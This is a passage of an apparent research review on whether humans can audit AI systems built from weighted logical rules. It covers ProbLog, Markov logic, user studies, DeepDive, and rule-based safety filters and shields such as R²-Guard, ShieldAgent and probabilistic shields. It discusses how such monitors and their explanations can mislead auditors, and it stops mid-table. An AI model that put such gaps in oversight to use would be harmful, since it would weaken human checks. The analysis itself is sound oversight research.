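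An intervention in ProbLog deletes every rule that concludes the statement in question and then fixes the statement's value. In the burglary program, suppose an engineer sets off the alarm with a test button. The two alarm rules disappear and "alarm" becomes a plain fact. The probability that John calls is 0.7, as it would be for any ringing alarm, but the probability of a burglary stays at 0.1 rather than rising to 0.357, as it would if the alarm had rung by itself. Similarly, cutting the alarm's wires leaves the probability of a burglary at 0.1, whereas observing that a working alarm is silent reduces it to 0.

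Rückschloß and Weitkämper prove that this works for all stratified ProbLog programs, where no statement depends on its own negation through a loop of rules. In these programs, rules about effects never change the probabilities of their causes, so an intervention changes only what is downstream of it.

Outside this class, the usual semantics can give absurd answers. In one of their examples, Anna and Kilian are at home when the doorbell rings, and each answers if they hear it and the other doesn't go. Anna hears it with probability 2/3 and Kilian with probability 3/4. The probability that Anna answers is 5/12. Adding a rule that one of two visiting children, Lukas or Martina, gets to eat a bar of chocolate if Anna answers raises this probability to 1/2, because the semantics counts "Anna answers and Lukas eats" and "Anna answers and Martina eats" as separate possibilities. If Martina decides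 not to eat any chocolate, the probability drops back to 5/12. A "what if" explanation based on this program would therefore wrongly imply that Martina's decision affects who answers the door.

Weights like those of Markov logic cause the same problem even without loops. Rückschloß and Weitkämper show this in LP^MLN, a language that attaches such weights to the rules of a logic program. In everyday terms, their example has one rule that the power is on and another that an emergency lamp lights if the power is off, each with weight ln 2, or about 0.69. The probability that the power is on is 4/7. Removing the lamp and its rule raises that probability to 2/3, although the lamp has no effect on the power. In the same way, adding a rule about cancer to the network lowered the probability that Anna smokes.

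Their remedy is a new semantics that settles causes before effects. Under it, Anna answers the door with probability 5/12 whatever the children do, and the power has a 2/3 probability of being on, with or without the lamp. For stratified ProbLog programs, it gives the same probabilities as the old semantics.

Questions about a particular night need a further step. To find the probability that an alarm that rang would still have rung without an earthquake, the system must first update on the alarm, which raises the chance of a burglary to 0.357, and then remove the earthquake. This gives 0.357, whereas removing the earthquake without the update would give 0.1. The theorems cover interventions but not this kind of question.

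They also take the direction of each rule as given. A programmer could write "a person smokes if they carry matches" and choose probabilities that perfectly fit survey data on smoking and carrying matches. The program would be stratified, and its proofs would be faithful to its rules and to its inference, but it would wrongly predict that giving people matches makes them more likely to smoke.

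## Can people check the rules and explanations they are shown?

A faithful explanation helps an auditor only if the auditor can read it and notice what is wrong. One obstacle is size. The rule that the friends of a person's friends are also that person's friends has three variables, so with 1,000 people it has 1,000³ groundings, or a billion. Reading them all at one per second without a break would take almost 32 years, and adding one more person would create about three million more.

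No auditor would read all the groundings of this rule, because they have the same form. But the probability of a statement depends on every grounding that contains it. "Anna is Bob's friend" appears in almost 3,000 of them, and nearly all of those mention other friendships that may be just as uncertain. A reader can judge from the one-line rule whether it is sensible, but not what probability the model will compute for Anna being Bob's friend.

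In his 2013 post for MIRI, Muehlhauser asked whether logic would keep its advantage over Bayesian networks at 100,000 rules instead of 200. Nobody appears to have tested people on rule sets of either size. The experiments described below used programs of about eight rules at most, or single specifications. Between them, they measured whether people liked an explanation, trusted the system, could predict what follows from the rules, and could find errors. An auditor needs the last two abilities. Trust is useful to an auditor only if it is higher when the system is right than when it is wrong, and liking an explanation is no evidence that the system is right.

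### Applying rules to new cases

*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) measured understanding by how accurately people could apply a logic program to new cases. In the study, 78 students who had taken a course in the programming language Prolog received a family tree and four short programs, each defining a relation called "p". For each program, they answered seven questions, such as whether p holds between two particular people, and tried to give p a meaningful name.

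| Relation | Students who named it correctly | Their average score out of 7 | Average score of those who named it wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

The great-grandparent program had up to eight rules and the ancestor program only four, yet students found "ancestor" much harder. Its definition refers to itself: x is an ancestor of y if x is a parent of someone who is an ancestor of y. The number of rules is therefore a poor guide to how hard a program is to understand, which makes Muehlhauser's comparison harder to settle by counting. (Everyone saw "ancestor" last, so tiredness may have played a part.)

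Students also did better when the rules used the words "father" and "mother" instead of arbitrary symbols. This is an advantage only if the names are accurate. If a car has learned to classify pedestrians as red lights, familiar names will make its rules easier to follow but the mistake harder to suspect.

In a second experiment, Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as a problem in chemistry. They asked 22 students to work out the rules from examples, and only one succeeded. The other 21 answered an average of 1.76 out of seven questions correctly. After they saw four rules that a learning program had found, their average rose to 5.24. A separate group of 21 students, who saw the rules straight away, averaged 4.33. The difference between 5.24 and 4.33 is not significant, so practice alone is unlikely to explain the first group's improvement.

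This is good evidence that people can use rules a machine has learned. But the rules were correct and had no weights, and the readers had a background in logic. The experiment did not test whether the readers would have noticed a wrong rule.

### Explanations that did harm

An explanation can also leave people worse at a task. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses, with islands and resources in place of lines. A program had learned rules for winning, which the researchers turned into text and pictures. To win in two moves, for example, a player should make a move that creates two pairs and leaves the opponent with none. A pair is two marks in a line with the third square empty. The rule for winning in three moves had seven parts and required thinking several moves ahead.

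The main comparison involved 58 people, recruited online, who had done moderately well on a first test. Half then practised with the correct answers, and the other half practised with both the correct answers and explanations. The explanations improved play when a win was two moves away and made no clear difference when it was one move away. When it was three moves away, people who had seen explanations did worse than before.

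Ai and colleagues conclude that an explanation helps only if it is short enough to learn and takes less effort to apply than solving the problem directly. They measure how hard an explanation is to learn by the number of programs a learner might have to consider. In this game, each extra rule multiplies that number by 32, so there are about 1,000 possible programs with two rules, a million with four and 34 billion with seven. They estimate from players' written descriptions of their strategies that the online group could learn at most about two rules, and a group of university students about four.

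These limits are rough because only 13 students took part, and three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had shown no consistent effect. The players also had to remember the rules, whereas an auditor can refer to them.

### Judging what a specification guarantees

*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested people on a task much closer to an audit. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for stating what must be true of a system and when. The 62 participants saw a simple game of capture the flag and a specification that constrained how the blue team could move. They had to decide whether all plans that obeyed the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could obey it.

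For instance, a specification might require blue to bring the flag home within 30 steps and to avoid red players for the first ten. This allows blue to run into a red player at step 15, even though the specification sounds sensible. To notice the gap, a reader has to think about what the rules don't forbid.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored 50% on average. People were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

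Some specifications appeared as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, though participants preferred the English. Their confidence was almost the same whether they were right or wrong. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, were highly confident in both cases. Familiarity correlated weakly with higher scores.

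Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed temporal logic specifications were interpretable. None had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

Professional auditors might do better, since the task was new to all the participants and mistakes had little consequence for them. Experts in formal methods do not necessarily practise checking specifications by hand. Siu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which students on a specification course interpreted symbols correctly 89% of the time and logical implications 79% of the time, though accuracy fell to 63% for incomplete operations.

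*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study, tested whether people do better if they have to show their work. In the study, 55 people each judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. Two groups had to support their answers by drawing routes through the game, with three winning routes for "valid" or one losing route for "invalid". One of these groups also got automatic feedback on whether its routes obeyed the specification. Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing, and neither route-drawing group differed significantly from people who drew no routes. The scoring may have hidden some benefit, because people in the feedback group who gave up after three failed attempts got no credit even if they then guessed correctly.

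STL rules are strict, so these readers did not have to deal with weights. An auditor of a Markov logic network would face the same question about every possible case and also have to work out which rule prevails when two conflict.

### Explanations that people find persuasive

Probabilistic soft logic (PSL) has had a larger user study, but it measured how much people liked the explanations. In *Personalized Explanations for Hybrid Recommender Systems*, Kouki, Schaffer and colleagues (2019) built a music recommender from eight PSL rules. One rule says that people listen to the artists that similar users listen to. For an offline test, they collected data on 55,641 users and 74,728 artists. Applied to all of them, that rule alone would have more than 230 trillion groundings, so the system uses only each user's 20 most similar users and a limited list of artists.

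The system turns groundings into sentences, such as "Your friend Cindy likes U2", and shows at most three for each rule. Kouki and colleagues asked 198 users of the music site last.fm how persuasive they found these sentences. Users preferred explanations based on similar artists to those based on friends or similar users, and they preferred text to diagrams. When asked to rank the kinds of explanation they found interesting, almost 40% ranked none, and the rest ranked about four on average.

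Participants answered one question about whether an explanation made the recommendation process clear, but none had to predict a recommendation or find a faulty rule. They could easily have missed a fault in the explanations themselves. The software chose groundings that involved the highest similarity, which were not necessarily the ones that affected the recommendation. A PSL grounding satisfied by a margin has no effect on the recommendation, but the software could still show it as a reason.

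Research on explanations has often neglected their use in finding errors. *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020) found that none of the user studies it analysed focused on debugging or on scrutability (letting users tell a system that it is wrong). According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), user studies typically measure task performance, how well trust matches accuracy, or self-reported understanding and trust, and their results are often inconsistent.

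### Recent studies of error finding

There appears to be no study from 2025 or 2026 in which people looked for errors in weighted rules or in a neurosymbolic system's explanations. The closest evidence is about other kinds of explanation.

People can be good at checking explanations when the error is visible. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025), a model explained its answers by placing a box on an image. Participants' rate of agreement was 0.80 when the box was in the right place and 0.18 when it was not. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) studies models closer to the hybrids, since both rely on named concepts. Computer science graduate students marked the concepts they thought a model should not rely on, but the study had only six sessions.

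Errors in reasoning are harder to see. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people on deliberately flawed chains of reasoning. Those who noticed a flaw trusted the model much less, while those who missed it trusted the model almost as much as when the reasoning was sound. Missing steps were the hardest flaws to detect, which is a concern for ProbLog explanations that show only the best proof.

A good test also needs enough wrong answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) points out that if an AI is nearly always right, people who trust every answer will look like careful checkers. With a system that is right 95% of the time, a person who approves everything scores 95%. Researchers who want to know whether ProbLog proofs help auditors would therefore have to plant errors in the rules, the probabilities and the neural predicates, and count how many of those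 errors people find.

### Better interfaces

Muehlhauser also asked how much of a system's transparency depends on its interface. The STL experiments are discouraging, since neither plain English nor drawing routes clearly improved accuracy, but they tested only a few designs. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people examples of the behaviour that a specification allows, or asking them which of several specifications is valid, because people are biased towards approving a specification shown alone.

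A tool called STL Debugger displays what a formula means and generates examples, so that a user can compare the formula with what they intended and revise it. Researchers used the tool to describe dangerous traffic situations. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) reports that it helped even people with a background in logic, but does not measure how much.

The order of presentation may matter too. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) found in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* that people understood learned rules better when they studied simpler concepts before more complex ones. An interface could introduce a large rule set in the same way, although a rule may behave differently when combined with others.

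### Asking questions instead of reading rules

An auditor can also ask the system questions instead of reading its rules. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents an interface for doing this with agents that learn by trial and error. A user might ask for video clips in which a simulated car starts behind another car in lane 1 and ends in lane 4. The user picks these conditions from menus, and the software translates them into temporal logic and searches a library of recordings.

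People without training in logic could write and understand such queries. In a second study, participants with some knowledge of AI who used the queries were better at identifying an agent's faults than people who saw a fixed summary of its behaviour. These agents had no readable rules, but the method would also suit a hybrid. The second study is some of the best evidence for any of the replies, because it tested whether people could find faults, and the new method did better.

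It is hard for an auditor to know which queries to make. The menus for the driving task allow 30,000 queries, and those for a simple video game allow almost 11 billion. The smoking and friendship network has 10,200 statements for 100 people, so asking for the probability of each statement given each of the others would take about 104 million queries. Muehlhauser was right that querying works on models too large to read, but an auditor who never thinks of the right query will miss the fault.

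The computer can choose the questions instead. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the user labels examples of behaviour as acceptable or not, and never has to read a formula. Each label eliminates every candidate formula that disagrees with it. If each label eliminated half of the candidates, 20 labels would narrow a million formulas to one. However, the paper's worked example uses a simulated teacher, so it doesn't show how well the method works with people who get tired or change their minds about what they want.

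### AI assistants that search the rules

An AI assistant could search a rule set for conflicts, surprising consequences and cases where the system would do harm. Saunders and colleagues (2022) tested similar help with summaries of texts, and people who saw a language model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than they did unaided. Language models have improved a lot since then, but nobody appears to have run such a test with weighted rules.

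Rules do have an advantage here, because the auditor can often check what the assistant finds. In capture the flag, one losing route that obeys the specification proves the specification invalid, and a simple program can confirm that the route obeys it. If an assistant reports that a ProbLog program gives a dangerous action a 0.9 probability of being safe, the auditor can run that query. The auditor then only has to judge whether the action is dangerous, which is easier than finding the case among millions. But if the assistant reports that it found no problems, the auditor has to trust it, unless the search provably covered every case.

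## What has been audited in systems put to use?

People who build working systems have to find faults in much larger rule sets than experimenters have shown to volunteers. The fullest account of how they do it comes from DeepDive, a program developed mainly at Stanford University that turns text into databases. Scientists, companies and police forces have used these databases. Most other systems that combine weighted rules with learned components have run only on benchmarks, in simulations or on past cases.

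### How DeepDive works

*Extracting Databases from Dark Data with DeepDive* (Zhang, Shin and colleagues) uses the example of a database of married couples drawn from news articles. The first rule lists every pair of people named in the same sentence. A second rule ties the chance that a pair is married to the words between their names, with a learned weight for each phrase, such as "and his wife". Further rules connect one fact with another. *Feature Engineering for Knowledge Base Construction* (Ré, Sadeghian and colleagues, 2014) gives a weight of −2 to any two marriages of the same person, which makes a world containing both marriages about seven times less probable, other things being equal.

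DeepDive grounds these rules into a network much like a Markov logic network, learns the weights, and estimates the probability of each fact by sampling. It adds a fact to the database if its probability is above a threshold that the user chooses, such as 0.95.

DeepDive learns the weights from examples with known answers, which people rarely write by hand. Instead, an engineer might, for example, take an incomplete list of married couples and write a rule that labels every sentence naming both members of a couple as a statement that they are married. Some labels are wrong, because a sentence may report only that the two attended a dinner. Zhang and colleagues rely on the large number of examples to outweigh such errors. An auditor therefore has to read both the rules that make predictions and the rules that made the labels.

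Ré and colleagues first used a rule language based on Markov logic, but found that scientists were unfamiliar with it. They switched to database queries for the large operations and let users write the rest in almost any programming language. The later version of the system that Zhang and colleagues describe returns to a logical rule language, DDlog, and engineers write the features in Python. Ré and colleagues call the learning and inference phase "largely opaque to the user". This was partly deliberate, since they wanted users to think about the text rather than the algorithms.

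### PaleoDeepDive against human readers

Palaeontologists have spent about nine years of continuous work copying facts about fossils from some 40,000 publications into the Paleobiology Database. *A machine-compiled macroevolutionary history of Phanerozoic life* (Peters, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) describes PaleoDeepDive, a system built to do this automatically, and compares it with the human-built database on 11,782 documents that both covered.

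A geologist could check some of the system's rules. One is that a rock formation from the Namurian is also from the Carboniferous, the longer period that contains it. Another is that a formation is unlikely to span more than 200 million years. The learned part consists of weights for phrases, grammatical patterns and other features of the documents. The system had 945,117 weights for these documents and 12.4 million for a larger collection, which would take 143 days to read at one weight per second.

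Peters and colleagues instead drew random samples of facts from both databases, mixed them, and checked each fact against its source document without knowing which database it came from. The last column of the table shows roughly how much of the human-built database the system recovered.

| Kind of fact | Human-built database: correct | PaleoDeepDive: correct | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
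| Classification of an organism | 92% | 97% | 39% |
| Age of a rock formation | 89% | 96% | 69% |
| Location of a formation | 90% | 92% | 36% |
| Formation in which a fossil occurs | 84% | 94% | 21% |

The differences in accuracy for ages and for fossils' formations were statistically significant. In a second blind test, eight scientists checked 481 facts about classification from five documents. On average, they found errors in 10% of the machine's facts and 14% of the humans', though their assessments varied widely. Peters and colleagues caution that the two databases are not strictly comparable, partly because the system handled only the most common kinds of statement about classification.

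The facts in the database were therefore about as reliable as those that people had entered, but many were missing. Peters and colleagues examined ten documents to find out why. Software that converts scanned pages into text caused 56% of the omissions, and failures to recognise tables caused 29%. Only 15% came from a lack of features for complicated expressions. An auditor who read every rule would have overlooked most of these faults, because they arose before the system applied the rules.

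One gap in PaleoDeepDive's results did come from a design decision that people could read and reason about, so Peters and colleagues could explain it without looking at any weights. The system ignored fossils in any document that did not name a well-defined rock formation. Such documents are more common for recent periods, so the system underestimated recent diversity.

They also measured what the rules contributed by removing some of them. With all the rules, changes in diversity over time had a correlation of 0.82 with those in the human-built database. Without the rules that connect facts to one another, the correlation fell to 0.64. Removing only the rules that connect different kinds of fact, such as the rule that a name cannot be both a formation and a place, made little difference, and someone reading the rules could hardly have predicted which group mattered.

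The comparison also revealed faults in the human-built database. About half of the ages that people had assigned to fossils did not appear in the cited publication. The contributors had often used better evidence from elsewhere, but the database did not record it. PaleoDeepDive links each fact to the passage it came from, so a reader can check the fact without understanding how the system computed its probability.

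### How DeepDive's developers find faults

DeepDive's developers start with a calibration plot, which groups facts by estimated probability and shows what share of each group is correct. About 95% of the facts with probability 0.95 should be correct. A second chart shows how many facts fall into each group. Ré and colleagues want most facts to lie near 0 or 1, because a cluster around 0.5 suggests that the system lacks useful features for some type of example.

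A calibration check tests the whole system at once, including the approximate inference, and people can read the result without knowing the rules. But it does not identify the cause of a problem. According to Peters and colleagues, bad calibration can result from too little training data, a small test set, a sampler that explores the possible worlds poorly, or software bugs.

Good calibration overall can also hide a fault that affects only some of the facts. Suppose a system assigns 1,000 facts a probability of 0.95. Of these, 900 come from clean text and are right 99% of the time, while 100 come from scanned tables and are right 59% of the time. In total, 950 are right, so the calibration plot looks perfect. An auditor would have to plot the facts from tables separately to find the problem.

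An engineer looks for particular faults through what Zhang and colleagues call an error analysis. The engineer or a subject expert marks about 100 extracted facts as right or wrong, then takes about 100 correct facts from the documents and checks whether the system found them. At this sample size, a measured accuracy of 95% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The engineer then sorts the mistakes into groups, such as "bad doctor name from addresses", and starts with the largest group.

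For each group, the engineer first checks whether the system considered the right answer at all. If it did, the engineer checks whether a person could tell the right answer from the wrong ones using only the features that the system had. If a person could, the learned weights are probably at fault, usually because the training examples did not cover the case.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a program that looks for doctors' names. The letters "Dr" before a word suggest a doctor, but in an address they may stand for "Drive", and the next word may be a city. A second feature records whether the word is inside an address. If none of the labelled examples come from addresses, the program cannot learn how to balance the two features. The engineer fixes this by adding a labelling rule that covers addresses and retraining the system.

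Weights are therefore useful in debugging, but engineers consult them late and treat them as a symptom. DeepDive's debugging tool displays how often each feature occurred in the training data, so an engineer can spot a weight that rests on too few examples. This partly answers the objection that learned weights look equally precise whether or not the data determine them. However, the counts do not show whether the data can separate the effects of two features.

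Zhang and colleagues admit that one kind of mistake is "extremely hard to detect". Suppose an engineer labels a word as a gene if it appears in a list of known genes, and also gives the system the feature "appears in the list". The feature predicts the labels perfectly, so training gives it all the weight and the useful features none. The system then finds only genes already in the list. Each rule is sensible when read separately. If the same list supplied the labels for the test set, the calibration plot would also look excellent. Checking a sample of genes taken directly from the documents could expose the fault, because the system would miss those not in the list.

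Strict rules also caused problems. New engineers often began by writing text patterns, such as "any capitalised word after Dr", and kept adding more to fix the remaining mistakes. They ended up with pages of obscure expressions that were hard to debug. Zhang and colleagues recall this approach working only for phone numbers and email addresses.

They consider readable features essential to error analysis because an engineer has to judge whether the features contain enough information for a correct answer. They also report that experienced engineers can now build a good database in one or two days, down from several months. They attribute this to better tools, practices and training, and they did not compare these engineers with others who had to debug a system with unreadable features. Even so, the error analysis is the best evidence that people can use the readable parts of a large hybrid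 to find and repair faults.

### Policing, insurance and medicine

DeepDive's most consequential use was in the search for victims of human trafficking. Zhang and colleagues ran it on about 45 million advertisements for sex work and half a million forum posts. It extracted prices, locations and other details that may be warning signs, such as a person advertising in several cities in quick succession. Several law enforcement agencies received the data and used it in at least one arrest.

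Here a mistake could direct police attention to the wrong person, and misreading a detail in even 1% of the advertisements would affect 450,000 of them. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the warning signs pointed to someone who was not a victim. Calibration plots for the extracted details could not be used to estimate this rate, because it depends on whether the signs are good evidence of trafficking as well as on whether DeepDive extracted them correctly.

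Zhang and colleagues also list insurance among DeepDive's deployments, but give no results for it. In medicine, they were developing a database of links between genes and symptoms to help doctors find research on rare genetic illnesses. Each link would name its source paper, so a doctor could check it before relying on it. Reading the paper would catch many false links, but would not reveal links the system had failed to extract.

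### Diagnosing computer failures

Schoenfisch, von Stülpnagel and colleagues used Markov logic to find out why computer services fail (*Using Abduction in Markov Logic Networks for Root Cause Analysis*, 2015). Under one strict rule, a service is down if it depends on a component that is down. Possible causes have negative weights, such as −1.2 for malicious software on the mail server, because they are rare. Experts can estimate the weights, or developers can derive them from failure data. MAP inference then finds the most probable cause of the failure.

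Schoenfisch and colleagues tried this on two real failures in their own network, but only in hindsight and with their administrators' help. In the first, an office printer could print and copy but could not email scans. The system's diagnosis was that somebody had been guessing passwords on the authentication server. That was the right server, since the printer's account there had been suspended, but the researchers could not establish whether password guessing was the reason.

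In the second case, a server that stored program code had become slow. The system first suggested that the server's virtual machine was overloaded, which the researchers ruled out. When they added that a website on the same hardware was also slow, the system correctly suggested network congestion. The original investigation had taken much longer and involved more guesswork.

This use is promising because an administrator can test each suggestion and enter the result as new evidence, without having to judge from the weights whether the suggestion is plausible. But the display has the usual limits of MAP inference. If two causes have equal weights, the system picks one at random and omits the other. The researchers also knew about both failures when they described the network, so the cases do not show how the method would handle a new failure. They planned to run a field study in a computer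 centre once they had an interface that did not require users to write logical formulas.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* describes a system that flags images unlike a neural network's training images. The system has run only on benchmarks. For traffic signs, it uses separate networks to identify each sign's type, colour and shape, then checks whether these fit together using 43 weighted rules. One rule is that a stop sign is red and octagonal. If the networks' outputs break this rule, the image's unfamiliarity score rises by about 4.89, the rule's weight.

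That explanation is exact for the rules alone, but the rules alone ranked an unfamiliar image above a familiar one only 86% of the time, compared with 99.80% for a purely neural method and 99.89% for the two combined. The combined detector multiplies the rule score by the neural method's measure, between 0 and 1, of how ordinary the image is. Breaking the stop sign rule adds 2.4 to the combined score when that measure is 0.5, but only 0.05 when it is 0.01. A user who sees "rule broken, 4.89" would therefore be misled about how much the rule contributed.

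In another test, the three networks shared most of their internal layers, so their mistakes tended to coincide. The success rate of the rules alone fell from 86% to 54%, hardly better than chance. The rules had not changed, and nobody could have discovered the problem by reading them.

A program chose the rules for photographs of faces. It tried 702 candidates and kept five, including "everyone is young", "anyone who wears heavy makeup has grey hair" and "anyone who is not male has no beard". The second rule looks absurd unless its weight is negative, which would make the system treat people who satisfy it as less typical. The paper prints these rules without their weights, so a reader cannot tell whether the system treats people who satisfy them as more or less typical.

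The paper argues that explicit rules make biases easier to notice, and points to the beard rule as potentially insensitive. Here readable rules did help the system's developers spot a possible fault, but they did not report removing the rule or testing whether it caused mistakes. They also did not ask other people to look for faults in the five rules.

### Rules over safety classifiers

Mintong Kang and Bo Li introduced R²-Guard in 2024 to screen the inputs and outputs of language models. Learned classifiers estimate the probability that a text falls into categories such as self-harm or violence. Weighted rules, such as "if a text encourages self-harm, it is unsafe", then connect the categories with one another and with the overall verdict. Developers can learn the weights from labelled texts or from simulated classifier scores. The system calculates the probability that the text is unsafe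 using either a Markov logic network or a probabilistic circuit.

An auditor of such a system who wants to know what a classifier detected must look at its output before the rules change it. Suppose that one classifier gives "self-harm" a probability of 0.6, another gives "unsafe" 0.5, and a Markov logic network combines them with the rule that self-harm implies unsafe, at a weight of 3. The probability of "unsafe" rises to 0.70, as intended, but the probability of "self-harm" falls to 0.44, just as the smoking rule made Anna less likely to smoke.

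Kang and Li tested R²-Guard on six standard collections of texts against eight other safety filters. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages, R²-Guard scored 30.2% higher than Llama Guard, a widely used filter from Meta. These results are evidence that rules about related categories can improve classification, but they don't show whether a moderator could use the rules to find out why the filter blocked a harmless message.

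ShieldAgent (Zhaorun Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) checks the actions of AI agents instead of single texts. A language model extracts rules from written policies, and the system groups them by the kind of action they govern. The reliability of that extraction is a separate question. Before an agent acts, ShieldAgent retrieves the relevant rules, checks them with software tools, and combines the results using learned weights. It outperformed earlier methods by 11.3% on average and detected 90.1% of violations. The benchmark built for it contains about 3,000 pairs of instructions and action sequences from six web environments.

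Explicit rules have an advantage here because an organisation can compare each one with the corresponding sentence in its policy. But these scores measure only whether the verdicts were right. As with the music recommender built on PSL, a good score doesn't show whether anyone can find a mistake by reading the reasons.

### Shields and flight plans

A shield is a component that stops a learning agent from taking dangerous actions. In 2023, Wen-Chi Yang and colleagues published a probabilistic version that uses a ProbLog program to calculate the probability that each action is safe. The shield multiplies this by the agent's original probability of choosing the action, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

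Suppose a driving agent would accelerate with probability 0.7 and brake with probability 0.3. Its sensors assign a probability of 0.8 to an obstacle ahead, and the only safety rule is that accelerating towards an obstacle is unsafe. Accelerating is then safe with probability 0.2 and braking with probability 1. The shield multiplies each action's original probability by its probability of being safe, which gives 0.14 and 0.3, and then rescales the results, so the agent accelerates with probability 0.32. The rule is clear, but the car still accelerates towards a probable obstacle almost a third of the time. If the sensors had wrongly assigned the obstacle a probability of 0.01, the shield would have left the agent's probability of accelerating almost unchanged.

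Yang and colleagues tested their shield in simulated games and car racing, where agents acted more safely and earned more reward than with other shields. They did not measure whether people could understand the shield or correct its program. Marra and colleagues distinguish between encouraging an agent to comply and enforcing compliance, and note that a shield's guarantees depend on assumptions about perception and the environment. An auditor would therefore have to test the sensors as well as read the program.

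Simon Kohaut and colleagues use a related method to plan drone flights. Their system, ProMis, combines rules from aviation law and the operator's own requirements with uncertain map data. Its programs are "hybrid" because they handle continuous quantities, such as the distance to a road, as well as true-or-false statements. ProMis maps the probability that a drone at each location would satisfy the rules. A later version connects the system to language models and neural vision systems.

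An operator could misread such a map, even though it is easy to look at. Suppose a route passes through 100 locations, and each satisfies the rules with probability 0.99. If the errors are independent, the whole route satisfies the rules with probability 0.37. If the only possible error is that the entire map is slightly out of place, that probability could be as high as 0.99. The map gives a separate probability for each location, so an operator can't tell from it which figure is closer to the truth. Kohaut and colleagues describe their method as interpretable, but they support its usefulness with computed scenarios rather than a test of whether operators or regulators read the maps correctly.

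### Who did the inspecting

The table compares what people examined in each system and what the readable rules did for them.

| System | Stage of use | What people examined | What the readable parts contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDive | Deployed, including by police | Samples of facts, features and weights | Engineers traced mistakes to missing features or labels and fixed them |
| PaleoDeepDive | Used in research | Facts against their sources; reasons for missing facts | Explained a shortage of recent fossils |
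| Diagnosis of computer failures | Two past cases | Suggested causes | Led to causes that people could test |
| Detection of unfamiliar images | Benchmarks | Benchmark scores; the learned rules | Developers noticed a possibly biased rule |
| R²-Guard and ShieldAgent | Benchmarks | Accuracy of verdicts | Not tested on people |
| Probabilistic logic shields | Simulations | Reward and safety | Not tested on people |
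| ProMis | Computed scenarios | Maps and computing time | Not tested on people |

In the successful cases, people could check the system against something else. DeepDive's engineers had the original documents, and the administrators could test a server. These checks would also work on a system without readable rules, although its developers might find it harder to tell what to repair. The evidence is weakest for the systems closest to AI safety, where researchers have measured performance but have not tested the value of the explanations.

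No independent audit of any of these systems appears to have been published. The nearest equivalent is the second blind test of PaleoDeepDive, but its developers organised it, and some of the assessors had helped run the human-built database. The test also covered only the extracted facts, not the rules or weights. Outsiders could audit more than this, because Peters and colleagues put their code and sample data online, and the code for the image detector is also public. Zhang and colleagues describe no outside check of the trafficking data, where a mistake could do the most harm.

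## Does it help if a language model writes the rules?

ShieldAgent gets its rules from a language model instead of from people or a database search. Such a model can turn a manual or a conversation into rules within minutes, and a separate program can then compute the answer. An auditor can follow that computation even though a neural network wrote the rules. But if the model mistranslates a sentence, the answer can be wrong even when every later step is correct.

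### From a sentence to a program

*From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind. The system combines Codex, an OpenAI language model trained on program code, with Church, a language for probabilistic programs. A probabilistic program makes random choices, so each run produces one possible world.

Their first example is a tug-of-war tournament. A person writes a program describing how such tournaments work. Each player has a strength, drawn from a bell curve with mean 50 and standard deviation 20, and a laziness between 0 and 1, which is the chance of not pulling at full strength in a match. Codex receives this program, a few sample translations and a new sentence, then translates the sentence into a line of Church, turning statements into conditions and questions into queries. Church runs the program many times, discards the runs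 that break a condition, and answers the query from the rest. From Josh's wins over Lio, then Alex, then both together, the system calculated a 23.9% chance that a newcomer called Gabe would beat him. It used 1,000 simulated worlds, so the margin of error is almost three percentage points.

Another example is about families. The sentence "Blake has 3 kids" becomes

```
(= (length (children-of 'blake)) 3)
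```

In words, the length of the list of Blake's children equals 3. Even an auditor who had never seen Church could probably confirm this translation.

The translator has to choose a precise meaning for vague words. Codex turned "pretty strong" into a strength above 60, "real slackers" into a laziness above 0.9, and "several of the faculty" into at least three people. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that such thresholds are arbitrary. A threshold of 60 counts 31% of players as pretty strong, whereas 70 would count 16%. But anyone can read the threshold in the program and dispute it, which nobody could have done if Codex had answered the question directly.

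Omissions are harder to spot. The story mentions that Lio and Alex lost to Josh "even working as a team", which suggests they cooperated well. The translation records only that they lost, because the tournament program can't represent teamwork.

The program can also contain assumptions that make a correct translation fail. The family-tree program allows at most three children. "Blake has 4 kids" would translate correctly, but no run could satisfy it, so Church would keep discarding runs forever. Wong and colleagues also let the language model write new concepts and whole world models, and an auditor would then have to look for assumptions like this in code that no person wrote.

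### How often translations fail

Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, measured how translation affects accuracy. Five language models each answered questions from four standard collections directly, and also translated them into a formal language for Z3, a program that solves logic problems. ProofWriter states all the premises a solver needs, ProntoQA consists of short chains of reasoning about invented categories, FOLIO uses more natural English, and StrategyQA requires general knowledge. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with direct answers first and the solver's second.

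| Model | ProofWriter | ProntoQA | FOLIO | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89 / 94 | 100 / 100 | 95 / 50 | 78 / 80 |
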